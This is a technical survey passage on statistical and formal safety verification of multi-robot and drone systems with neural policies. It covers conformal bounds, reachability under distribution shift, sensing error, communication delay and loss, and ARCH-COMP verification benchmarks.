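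The proof only counts ranks. It assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 only if it is among the top five. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the general form:

$$\Pr\big(s_{n+1}\le s_{(k)}\big)\ge\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

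If $k = n+1$, there is no such score and the radius is infinite, so a finite bound at 5% requires at least 19 runs.

### What the probability covers

The 95% is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) point out that this guarantee strictly requires fresh calibration runs for every new run, whereas engineers normally calibrate once and keep the radius. If the calibration runs go unusually well, the radius is too small for all later runs. With $n=99$, about one calibration set in twenty gives a radius that covers less than 91% of new runs.

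A higher rank protects against this. To have confidence $1-\beta$ that a fixed radius covers at least $1-\delta$ of new runs, the rank must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\,1-\delta)\le k-1\big)\ge1-\beta .$$

Even the highest rank, $k=n$, meets this condition only if $(1-\delta)^n\le\beta$. With both $\delta$ and $\beta$ at 5%, that takes 59 independent runs instead of 19.

The probability also averages over the starting positions. If one mission in 25 starts in a particular corner and every such mission leaves the predicted region, the coverage can still be 96%.

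### One bound for the team or one for each agent

If each run gets a single score for the whole team, the required number of runs stays at 19 however many drones the team has. The drones in a run react to each other and share the same wind, so each run counts as one sample. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) likewise counts missions, not robots.

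But a single score gives every drone the same radius. If nine drones stay within 0.2 metres of their predictions and the tenth often strays by 2 metres, all ten get a radius of about 2 metres. Errors usually grow during a run, so the early steps get a radius that only the late steps need. It helps to divide each error by its typical size for that drone and step, provided those typical sizes come from other runs.

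The alternative is to compute a separate radius for each drone. To keep the total error probability at 5% for ten drones, a *union bound* allows each drone 0.5%, which requires at least 199 runs. Each radius is then based on that drone's own errors, but the union bound adds up the ten probabilities as if no two drones failed in the same run. If gusts push all ten off course together, the true probability that at least one drone fails may be close to 0.5%, and the radii are larger than the 5% target requires.

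Dividing the error probability among time steps, as *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) does, has the same drawback. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) divides 1% among 80 steps. With one score per run, that rule needs at least 7,999 calibration runs for a finite radius. The paper used 1,000 but reports finite intervals, so its experiments can't have followed the rule as written.

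*Scenario optimisation* chooses all the radii together. It finds the smallest set of a given shape that contains every sampled run. If the problem is convex and has $m$ adjustable numbers, then the probability that the set misses more than a share $\delta$ of new runs is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\delta^i(1-\delta)^{n-i}.$$

For a single radius this is $(1-\delta)^n$, the same condition as before. For ten radii, it avoids most of the cost of the union bound:

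| Bound at 5% for ten drones | Fewest runs, averaged over calibration sets | Fewest runs, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the team | 19 | 59 |
| Ten radii by scenario optimisation | – | 311 |
| Ten radii by a union bound | 199 | 1,058 |

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies both techniques to learned reachable tubes. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys conformal methods more widely.

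### Reachable sets from a learned model

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) combines sampling with ordinary reachability analysis to get a reachable set for a whole region of starting states, which a radius around one predicted path doesn't give. The method trains a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the system's runs, and computes a set $\bar S_t$ that contains every state the surrogate can reach at step $t$. It then uses separate runs to compute a radius $r$ for the surrogate's errors. Expanding each $\bar S_t$ by $r$ in every direction gives sets that contain the real state at every step of a new run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

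Only the first part of this calculation is a proof, and it applies only to the surrogate. The radius still depends on how often each initial state occurs, so the enlarged set may miss runs that begin in rare ones.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a least-squares model as the surrogate and computes that model's reachable sets with zonotopes. For a team, a linear surrogate of the joint state would preserve the relations between agents that separate boxes lose. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) makes statistical reachability more efficient with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, also account for which motions the agents' dynamics allow.

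In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) calibrate intervals for the unknown dynamics separately at each time step, then check safety for all dynamics within those intervals. They also train policies to stay verifiable for as many steps as possible.

### Sampling the memory of recurrent policies

Exact verification of recurrent policies has worked only on small networks, and looser methods include hidden states that no real history produces. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates what share of the hidden states that can occur would lead to a wrong action in a given situation.

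During training, the method records which hidden states occur in which situations and trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then samples hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many make the policy choose the wrong action. The error margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty about that rate, and the sampling error. Keeping the sampling error below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ requires $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ accepted samples.

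They tested one agent that must avoid obstacles on a grid, and two agents that must push a box together. The results below use a million samples and have a stated confidence of 99%:

| Task | Values in each agent's memory | Wrong actions | Error margin (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 27 ms |
| One agent, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 21 ms |
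| One agent, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 22 ms |
| Two agents, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | 18 ms |
| Two agents, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | 48 ms |

On the smallest grid, an exact calculation gave 1.44% and took almost four minutes. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, because most random hidden states never occur. The exact method exceeded its 45-minute limit on the 16 × 16 grid.

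For the two-agent tasks, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the results are compatible with no wrong actions and, on the larger grid, with almost 4%. The team's figure is that of its worst agent. If each of two agents fails for 1.73% of its hidden states, at least one could fail in twice that share of cases. In the box task, a "wrong action" means failing to push when in front of the box, which is a coordination failure rather than a collision.

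The margin may also be too small. On the larger box grid, the classifier accepted about 6.5% of the samples, and its measured error rate for one of the agents was 0.77%. If that rate applied to all the samples, almost 12% of the accepted hidden states could have been accepted wrongly. The method also handles only discrete environments. It covers one decision at a time and gives frequent and rare hidden states equal weight, so its percentages are not failure rates per run.

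### When the agents react to the bound

Using the bound can break exchangeability. Engineers record runs, compute a radius and give it to a safety filter, which steers a robot farther from the others. The others react to its new path, so the next runs come from a different distribution.

Strawn and colleagues placed one robot among two, four or six others and trained a network as its safety filter. With four others, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 in 1,000 test runs and timeouts from 14 to 8. Its regions contained 99% of the others' positions. The regions of a filter that assumed normally distributed errors contained all of them, but the robot stayed further from the others (3.9 metres on average instead of 3.1) and took 10.1 seconds to reach its goal instead of 8.3.

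Strawn and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot doesn't influence how the other agents move, although those agents ran a collision-avoidance policy. To check this assumption, they compared prediction errors in close and distant encounters, and found a difference only for the most distant. This evidence is indirect because they didn't compare runs with and without the filter. The filter is trained only to approximate the safety constraint, so it may sometimes violate the constraint.

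Binny and Dixit measured how much such reactions can matter. Their vehicles predict each other's motion with a neural network and plan by optimisation. They calibrated once with 1,000 runs, or repeatedly with 250 runs per round under the latest radius. A third version also retrained the predictor in each round. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used the conformal radius, and in the three-vehicle test all of them did:

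| Calibration | Two vehicles: errors above the radius (target 15%) | Collisions | Three vehicles: errors above the radius (target 10%) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

The same mistake made the radius far too large in one test and far too small in the other. With two vehicles, the large radius caused deadlocks, and the vehicle reached its goal safely in 90.5% of runs, compared with 97% for the version with retraining. The error figures are per prediction, so the share of runs with at least one error above the radius may be higher.

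Repeated calibration restores the guarantee only once the radius and the behaviour stop changing each other. Binny and Dixit prove that this happens if each round shrinks the difference between any two distributions of runs by a fixed factor. They don't show that their vehicles meet this condition, and in the three-vehicle test without retraining, the radius started to change again when they ran more rounds.

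### Correcting for a bounded shift

Engineers can keep a guarantee if they know a limit on how much the distribution of runs will change. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, a radius calibrated for 98% coverage still covers at least 95% of new runs. Calibrating for 98% instead of 95% takes at least 49 runs rather than 19 and usually gives a larger radius. If the shift may be 5 points or more, no finite radius guarantees 95% coverage.

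The shifts can add up across a team. If the behaviour of each of ten independent drones changes by up to 3 percentage points, the team's behaviour may change by up to 26. Measuring the shift also requires runs under the new conditions, and if engineers had enough of those runs, they could recalibrate instead.

When the shift comes from the engineers' own change to a policy, they can instead bound the response to that change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a change of size $\Delta$ in the robot's plan moves the other agents by at most $\beta_T\Delta$, with $\beta_T$ known. Adding $\beta_T\Delta$ to the radius then keeps the guarantee. However, $\beta_T$ can grow quickly with the horizon. If small differences grow by 10% per step, they are 117 times as large after 50 steps. For 95% confidence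 at a 5% error level, the paper's formula needs about 600 runs, while the exact binomial condition needs 59.

Cherenson and Panagou apply the same idea to whole teams. Each class of robot has a safety margin, and $\kappa$ limits how much a mission's score can rise per unit of change in the margins. With a single class, an old margin $r$ and a newly calibrated value $q<r$, the smallest permitted new margin is

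$$r'=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

The margin therefore moves only a fraction $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the way to $q$ in each round. If $q$ is larger than $r$ and $\kappa$ is 1 or more, no new margin satisfies the condition, and the method returns to a cautious initial margin that it assumes to be safe.

In the first test, six drones of two types carried a load together. Cherenson and Panagou derived values of $\kappa$ of about 0.11 and 0.32, ran 500 missions in each of five rounds, and aimed for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The margins for the unknown force on each drone fell from 1.5 newtons to 0.16 for the light drones and 1.48 for the heavy ones. The guarantee held, with coverage of 99.9% and 96.1%, well above the 90% target.

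The larger tests had 24 robots flying and driving in formation, in four teams of six, and 40 robots tracking targets, in four teams of ten. Each round had 300 missions. Coverage stayed above the 90% target in both tests, but in the formation test it fell below 90% without the correction for shift. It also fell below 90% for the aerial robots in that test when each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins.

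Cherenson and Panagou chose the values of $\kappa$ for these larger results without deriving them, so the results are observations. The values in the formation test were 9.4 and 10.3. With a single class, a value of 10.3 would let the margin move only 9% of the way in each round. A mission could also count as covered even if one ground robot in three, or one tracker in five of either type, exceeded its margin. None of the robots had a neural policy, although some of their controllers used learned models of the physics.

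An opponent that knows the radius can choose motions that fall outside it, and these corrections help only if the opponent's reaction has a known limit. *Adaptive* conformal prediction enlarges the radius after errors and shrinks it when predictions are accurate. It can keep the long-run error rate near a target even as behaviour changes, but the errors may still cluster in the most dangerous encounters.

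### Why a 95% bound is not a worst-case proof

A 95% bound allows about 50 in 1,000 missions to leave the predicted region, by any distance. Not all of these will end in a collision, but the bound doesn't rule collisions out. A worst-case proof would rule them out, even for starting states and disturbances that almost never occur in the samples. Smaller error probabilities also require many more runs. For an error probability of one in a million, even the average guarantee requires 999,999 runs.

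More samples don't easily turn a probabilistic bound into a proof. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to recover the reachable set itself, to within a distance $r$ everywhere. An estimate may miss very little probability and still be far from accurate, because the missing part can be a thin spike that extends a long way. They exclude such shapes among the starting sets, limit how fast the dynamics can stretch a set, and require that the samples not neglect any part of it. Even then, for some systems in this class, every method based on independent samples needs at least

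$$\frac{1}{2^{\,m+1}}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{m}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

of them, where $m$ is the number of state variables, $R$ measures the size of the starting set, $L$ limits the stretching, $T$ is the horizon and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.

Suppose the dynamics don't stretch the set and $r$ is a tenth of $R$. With $\delta=0.05$, one drone with 18 state variables requires about 4 trillion samples in the worst case, and six drones require about $10^{75}$. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the starting states adversarially, to find runs that end far from those already sampled. This improved accuracy for a given number of samples, but the number needed still grew with the dimension in the same way.

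## What happens to a guarantee when sensing is partial and messages are late or lost?

Most proofs described so far assume that each policy reads the exact current states of its neighbours. Real drones measure positions with some error, and they sometimes receive other drones' data late or not at all. A verifier can account for all of these errors, delays and losses, but each one adds situations that the proof must cover.

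### How each defect enters the model

With *sensor error*, the policy receives a state that differs from the true one. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) writes the observation as $o=h(x,\xi)$, where $\xi$ represents outside influences on the sensor, such as the lighting for a camera. It notes that verification research has focused on the case $h(x,\xi)=x$, in which the policy sees the full state. If each measurement is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the verifier must bound the policy's outputs over the reachable set expanded by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes such noise throughout its formulation, and Lin and colleagues let an adversary choose the error.

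Even small sensing errors can break the guarantee. Suppose agent 1 on the line misjudges the gap by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step. The smallest possible gap after two steps is then $0.25-0.75\,\varepsilon$, so the agents are sure to stay at least 0.2 apart only if $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.067. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the gap can fall to 0.1. A tighter enclosure wouldn't remove this violation, because the agents can actually reach that gap.

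With a *delay* of $d$ steps, the policy reads $x^{N_i}_{k-d}$ instead of $x^{N_i}_k$. The current joint state then no longer determines the next one, so the verifier has to add the past:

$$z_k=(x_k,\,x_{k-1},\,\dots,\,x_{k-d}).$$

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, 2025) adds past states and past control inputs to the current state of a linear system. For the six drones of Chiu and colleagues, adding the past states for a five-step delay would raise the joint state from 108 numbers to 648, or to 288 if the history contains only the positions and velocities that the drones send.

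With *packet loss*, each link either delivers fresh data or leaves the receiver with what it already had:

$$m^{ij}_k=\begin{cases}x^j_k & \text{if } A^{ij}_k=1,\\ m^{ij}_{k-1} & \text{if } A^{ij}_k=0.\end{cases}$$

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) uses such an indicator $A$ for messages between groups of robots. A worst-case proof must allow both values of $A$ at every step. Six drones that each listen to two neighbours have 12 links, so there are 4,096 possible combinations of values per step.

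Each lost message makes the data one step older, and a fresh message resets their age to zero. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) models the delay of a remote controller this way, with known probabilities and a known upper limit. Without an upper limit, the data can be arbitrarily old, and a worst-case proof can't rely on them.

A verifier can avoid storing the past by treating old data as current data with a larger error. If a neighbour flies at up to $v$ and its last report is $\tau$ seconds old, it is within $v\tau$ of the reported position. For a top speed of 10 metres per second and a report half a second old, that is 5 metres. If the report includes the neighbour's velocity, and the neighbour can't accelerate by more than 5 metres per second squared, the receiver can extrapolate its position to within about 0.6 metres. These bounds are sound and keep the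 joint state small. However, they let the error jump from one extreme to the other between steps, which can't happen with a real drone, so the verifier may raise false alarms.

### Which proofs survive a delay

Some contracts hold however late the messages are. In the earlier example, each agent follows $x_i^+=0.5x_i+g\,p(x_j)$ and guarantees that its state stays within $[-1,1]$. Old values of $x_j$ also lie in this range, so the same proof works for any delay and any pattern of losses. Sensor error of up to $\varepsilon$ tightens the condition to $g(1+\varepsilon)\le0.5$, because the policy's input can then reach $1+\varepsilon$.

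A proof that depends on the direction of an influence is more fragile. The pair with $a=1$ and $b=0.3$ was stable only because agent 2 pushed back against agent 1. If both agents act on data that are four steps old, the push comes too late and their states slowly grow. Collision avoidance also depends on direction, because a drone has to move away from its neighbour's current position.

### Aircraft networks with wrong or late inputs

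The clearest tests of neural policies under these defects involve two aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) divides the possible encounters into small cells, finds every advisory the networks can give in each cell, and then follows the aircraft's possible motion from cell to cell. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, use the same general approach.

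HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, has 40 networks, each with five layers of 25 units. The analysis proved that no near-collision can occur if the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight. Finding the advisories for 74 million cells took 227 processor-hours. When position errors could reach 5% of the distance to the intruder, this step took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis couldn't rule out that the advisories would keep reversing until the aircraft met.

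For VerticalCAS, the defect was a delay of up to three seconds in the pilot's response to an advisory to climb or descend. The verifier has to allow for any of the last three advisories being in effect, and it tracks which sequences of three advisories lead to each cell. With nine possible advisories, there are up to 729 such sequences.

The system was provably safe without pilot delay, but many near-collisions became reachable with it. For example, the system may advise a descent when the intruder is just above, while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, the system reverses its advice, and the pilot is late again. Adding a conventional rule that prevents a second reversal restored the proof without retraining the networks. In both systems, only one of the two aircraft had a neural policy.

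### Little work on several agents

Very little work proves anything about several neural policies under delay. The closest is *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*. It checks only reachable states, because the verifier would otherwise have to consider past states that couldn't have led to the present one. Its tests used maximum delays of 1 and 5. The certificates concern stability, so they don't prove that agents keep a safe distance. Farooq and Iqbal verify decision-tree copies of policies that communicate, but they assume that every message from a drone within eight cells arrives.

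Proofs covering both delay and loss exist for conventional controllers. Rodrigues da Silva and Lin (2016), in *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications*, verified that a vehicle avoids every collision that would be its own fault, provided the delay has a known limit. Akbarzadeh's method and *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) bound the probability of a violation when losses are independent. The latter also uses a buffer at the controlled system to cope with missing packets.

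The evidence for learned policies comes mostly from tests. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that, in tests with 50 trials per condition, four robots still reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of an episode. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) adds a learned filter that estimates current states from late data, so engineers don't have to retrain the policy. *DCT-MARL* (2025) instead trains platoon policies that take past actions and the delay as inputs.

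*Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (Ballotta and Talak, 2024) trained graph networks with ten simulated robots and measured safety over 100 runs per setting. A controller trained without delays became much less safe when messages were late, and a learned predictor of the neighbours' current states restored much of the lost safety. In the paper's model, delays grow with the number of robots in range. In one setting, messages from a robot with nine neighbours arrive 4.5 steps late on average, and the robot can move 0.054 units in that time, more than half the minimum distance of 0.1.

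Ballotta and Talak's robots discard messages older than a fixed limit. A robot with no recent message from a neighbour treats that neighbour as absent. If it has no neighbours left, it makes no correction. A worst-case proof would need the robot to assume instead that the neighbour is still present, somewhere in a region that grows until a new message arrives. Ballotta and Talak do not verify their learned certificate, though they call verification crucial for safety-critical use.

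Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the radio delay between one-tenth-scale cars and trained their policies with that delay. A safety filter widens its margins to allow for old data and triggers an emergency stop if no safe action exists. They call the filter's guarantee formal, but it holds only if the margin covers everything a neighbouring car can do during the delay.

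### Sending reachable sets instead of positions

A drone that receives another drone's position has to work out where the sender may have gone since. In *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), the sender does this instead. Each drone computes its own reachable set for the next $T$ seconds and broadcasts it with a time stamp. If a received set stays far enough from the receiver's own set, the two drones can't collide while both sets are valid.

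Every such guarantee has an expiry time. If drone $j$ computed its set at $t^j$, drone $i$ computed its own at $t^i$, and their clocks are off by at most $\delta_j$ and $\delta_i$, the guarantee lasts until

$$T_{\text{safe}}=\min\big(t^j+T-\delta_i-\delta_j,\;\; t^i+T\big).$$

In one example from the eight-quadrotor simulation, the received set was valid for another 1.651 seconds. Subtracting 0.006 seconds for clock errors left a guarantee of 1.645 seconds. A late message therefore shortens the guarantee without making it false, and a message that arrives after its expiry time provides no guarantee.

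The proof has a gap, however. The calculation keeps the drone's current control input fixed for the full two seconds, although the controller chooses a new input every 0.2 seconds. Strictly, the set covers only the time until the input next changes.

### Eight quadrotors outdoors

Phillips and colleagues adapted this method to real drones. Such tests are rare. Of 330 recent papers they surveyed on swarms and multi-robot systems, 8% included outdoor experiments and 1% used more than three drones. They made 140 vehicle flights, including six flights with all eight quadrotors. Each drone had a Raspberry Pi 4 computer, GPS, and a low-power radio.

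Every 0.5 seconds, each drone computed a box around the positions it could occupy over the next 4 seconds and broadcast it. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. To test this, the ground station interrupted a harmless tracking mission and sent all the drones to the same point.

The computation was fast and the radio was slow. These are the longest times that any drone recorded in the two phases of the experiment:

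| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the reachable set | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Encoding it | 0.016 ms | 0.008 ms |
| Broadcasting it | 970 ms | 2,772 ms |
| Decoding a received set | 0.13 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Checking for a collision | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |

The first row improved because the program changed its rule for starting a new round of computation. Each round halves the time step to tighten the box. At first, the program started another round whenever any of its 5 milliseconds remained. In the second phase, it started one only if a formula fitted to earlier timings predicted that the round would finish in time.

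Broadcasts took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average. In the first phase, two of the eight drones had much longer worst-case times than the others, despite identical hardware and software. After the longest delay in the second phase, a drone flying at its top speed of 10 metres per second could be 28 metres from where it computed its reachable set, with only 1.2 seconds of the 4-second horizon left. The simulator had delivered messages without realistic delays or losses, so this problem couldn't have appeared in simulation.

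On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues respond by choosing the period $T_v$ so that five messages can arrive before a collision. If losses are independent, at least one of the five arrives with probability $1-0.4^5\approx99\%$. The fifth message leaves $4T_v$ after the first and takes $\tau_b$ to arrive, so the condition is

$$T_v\le\frac{T-\tau_b}{4}.$$

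The published formula has $T+\tau_b$, which appears to be a sign error. For a broadcast time of 0.4 seconds, the corrected limit is 0.9 seconds instead of 1.1, and the period of 0.5 seconds satisfies both. For the worst broadcast time, the corrected limit is 0.31 seconds, which the 0.5-second period exceeds. Only three messages could then arrive before the collision, and the probability falls to 94%.

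The formula also counts the fifth message even if it arrives at the moment of impact. If a drone needs 2 seconds to stop, only four messages can arrive in time, even at the typical broadcast time, which gives 97%. Interference that blocks several messages in a row would lower these figures.

The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. If the attempts were independent, the failure rate is below about 2% with 95% confidence, but drones in the same flight share the same conditions. The eight-drone test was also easier than a conflict between two drones, because all eight were heading for one point and a message from any of the other seven could make a drone brake. If message losses are independent, all seven messages fail in the same round only 0.16% of the time.

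The collision check runs only on received sets, so the program does nothing when no message arrives. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that safety is then uncertain at best. A sound rule would make a drone brake as soon as the last valid set it has from any one of the other drones expires. At a broadcast time of 0.4 seconds, that happens after seven losses in a row on one link. Eight drones have 56 one-way links, so if losses are independent, some drone would have to brake about every nine seconds.

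### How many drones could take part?

Within one period, a drone computes and encodes its own set, then decodes and checks one set from every other drone. Phillips and colleagues derive the limit

$$N\le\frac{T_v-\tau_{rs}-\tau_e}{\tau_d+\tau_c}+1,$$

where $\tau_{rs}$, $\tau_e$, $\tau_d$ and $\tau_c$ are the times for computing, encoding, decoding and checking. They report a maximum of 3,968 drones, based on the first phase. The longest times in their own table give about 3,400. With the second-phase times, the limit falls to about 630, because the collision check took some sixty times as long.

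The limit of 630 drones accounts only for computation, and Phillips and colleagues say the network would fail well before the processor. Eight drones sent 16 messages per second and lost 40% of them, whereas 630 drones would send 1,260. Tran and colleagues included the transfer time for each message and estimated a limit of 64 to 168 drones, but their messages took only 1 to 3 milliseconds. With a broadcast time of 0.4 seconds, their formula would give a limit of two drones. That is too low, since eight drones did fly and several messages can be in transit at once. Finding the real limit would require measuring how delays and losses grow with team size.

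### What a neural policy would add

The field study did not use a neural policy. The boxes come from a constant-velocity model, with margins of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second for measurement error. With these margins, the box of a hovering drone extends 7.5 metres in each direction. If the drone then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it leaves the box after 1.7 seconds, well before the set expires.

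A box that covers every action the drone might take would avoid this error, but it would be so large that the drones would brake almost constantly. At the same acceleration, a drone can be 40 metres from its predicted position after 4 seconds, and the test area was only 7,800 square metres, about 88 metres on a side.

Analysing the policy could shrink the box, because a trained policy uses only some of the possible actions. At ten actions per second, the verifier would have to bound the network 40 times within the 5 milliseconds allowed. A single CROWN enclosure took more than ten times that long in tests by Fingerhut and colleagues. The policy also takes the neighbours' positions as input, so each drone's set depends on the others' sets, which arrive late or not at all.

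A shield could avoid this circular dependence by forbidding any action that takes the drone outside a set it has already broadcast, until that set expires. The other drones could then rely on a late message regardless of which network chose the actions, as lower-ranked vehicles rely on the reserved regions in priority planning. But each drone would be committed to its broadcast set for up to 4 seconds. A small set would leave it little room to react to anything new, while a large one would overlap with its neighbours' sets and make them brake.

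## How many agents, how large a network and how long a horizon have been handled?

The workshop series ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) holds a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results. Four tools took part: CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds on the network with Taylor models of the physics, and immrax encloses states in intervals and polytopes. The previous year's report, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), covered the same 12 benchmarks with a fifth tool, NNV.

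Almost no verdicts changed between the two years. The main progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach now proves a property of a double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40. Three of the 12 benchmarks include a second vehicle, but a neural network controls no more than one vehicle in each.

### A second vehicle without a second network

In the cruise-control benchmark, a network controls the rear car's acceleration. The front car brakes at a fixed command, regardless of what the rear car does. The tools must prove that, for five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds.

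In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, a small version of VerticalCAS advises one aircraft while the intruder holds its course. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. They are then still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation is not yet a near-collision.

The benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations, but tools that can't handle all the choices may fix one. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran two variants, one with the middle acceleration and one with whichever acceleration brings the aircraft closer at each step. These proofs don't cover everything the pilot may do. Even the second variant isn't a true worst case, because a different choice now can change the next advisory and lead to a closer encounter later.

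In the docking benchmark, a network controls a spacecraft that approaches a passive one. The passive craft only supplies the origin of the coordinates. The table shows these three benchmarks and two with a single vehicle:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.12 s | proved, 0.5 s |
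| Vertical avoidance | 3, plus last advisory | 9 networks of 100 | 10 | 3 proved, 5 falsified, at most 0.22 s each | 3 proved, 5 falsified, at most 0.39 s each | – | 2 proved, 2 falsified, at most 0.02 s each |
| Docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | unknown, 95 s | – | – | unknown, 7.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
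| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |

The immrax results are for a slightly different problem, because immrax assumes that the network updates its action continuously, whereas the other tools hold each action until the next control step. On a single pendulum, this difference led immrax to find a violation of a property that the other three tools proved.

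### Where the enclosures fail

The docking problem is still unsolved, although the physics is linear and the simulated runs look stable. The craft's speed must not exceed 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear speed limit, but CORA's reachable set also grows extremely large over the 40 steps, which suggests that the specification isn't the only problem.

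The starting set also leaves almost no room for error. At the nearest starting corner, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, a margin of under 2%. JuliaReach proved the property in seven seconds when it started from half the range of velocities.

The quadrotor's network must bring it to a target altitude and hold it there. The starting set varies six of the twelve state variables. CROWN-Reach and CORA both proved the property, though CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while CORA took about half a minute. Their agreement is reassuring because Wang and colleagues had found that CORA computed faulty reachable sets for a similar quadrotor. JuliaReach succeeded only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six directions, with a trillionth of the volume.

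The benchmark with the most steps is a pole balanced on a cart, where the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA verified this case in 227 seconds, after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each direction, or 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the enclosures looser, which would explain why 500 short steps are harder to verify than 50 longer ones that cover half as much time.

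### Policies trained to be verified

The navigation benchmark isolates the effect of training by using two networks of the same size for the same task, steering a robot past an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with updates that each used a set of possible states instead of a single state.

CORA verified the robustly trained network 181 times as fast as the first one, mainly because it no longer had to split the starting set. CROWN-Reach was only six times as fast, splitting the set into 25 pieces instead of 640. CORA's developers also developed this kind of training, and they use zonotopes for both training and verification, which may explain part of CORA's larger gain. But robust training also helped JuliaReach, which could verify only the robustly trained network.

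Robust training doesn't always make verification easy. For a benchmark in a separate competition on single networks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make their robustness provable. With 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 questions undecided. In one pair of networks, the wider one was slightly more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier could certify fewer of its answers (60.3% against 66.0%) and timed out more than twice as often.

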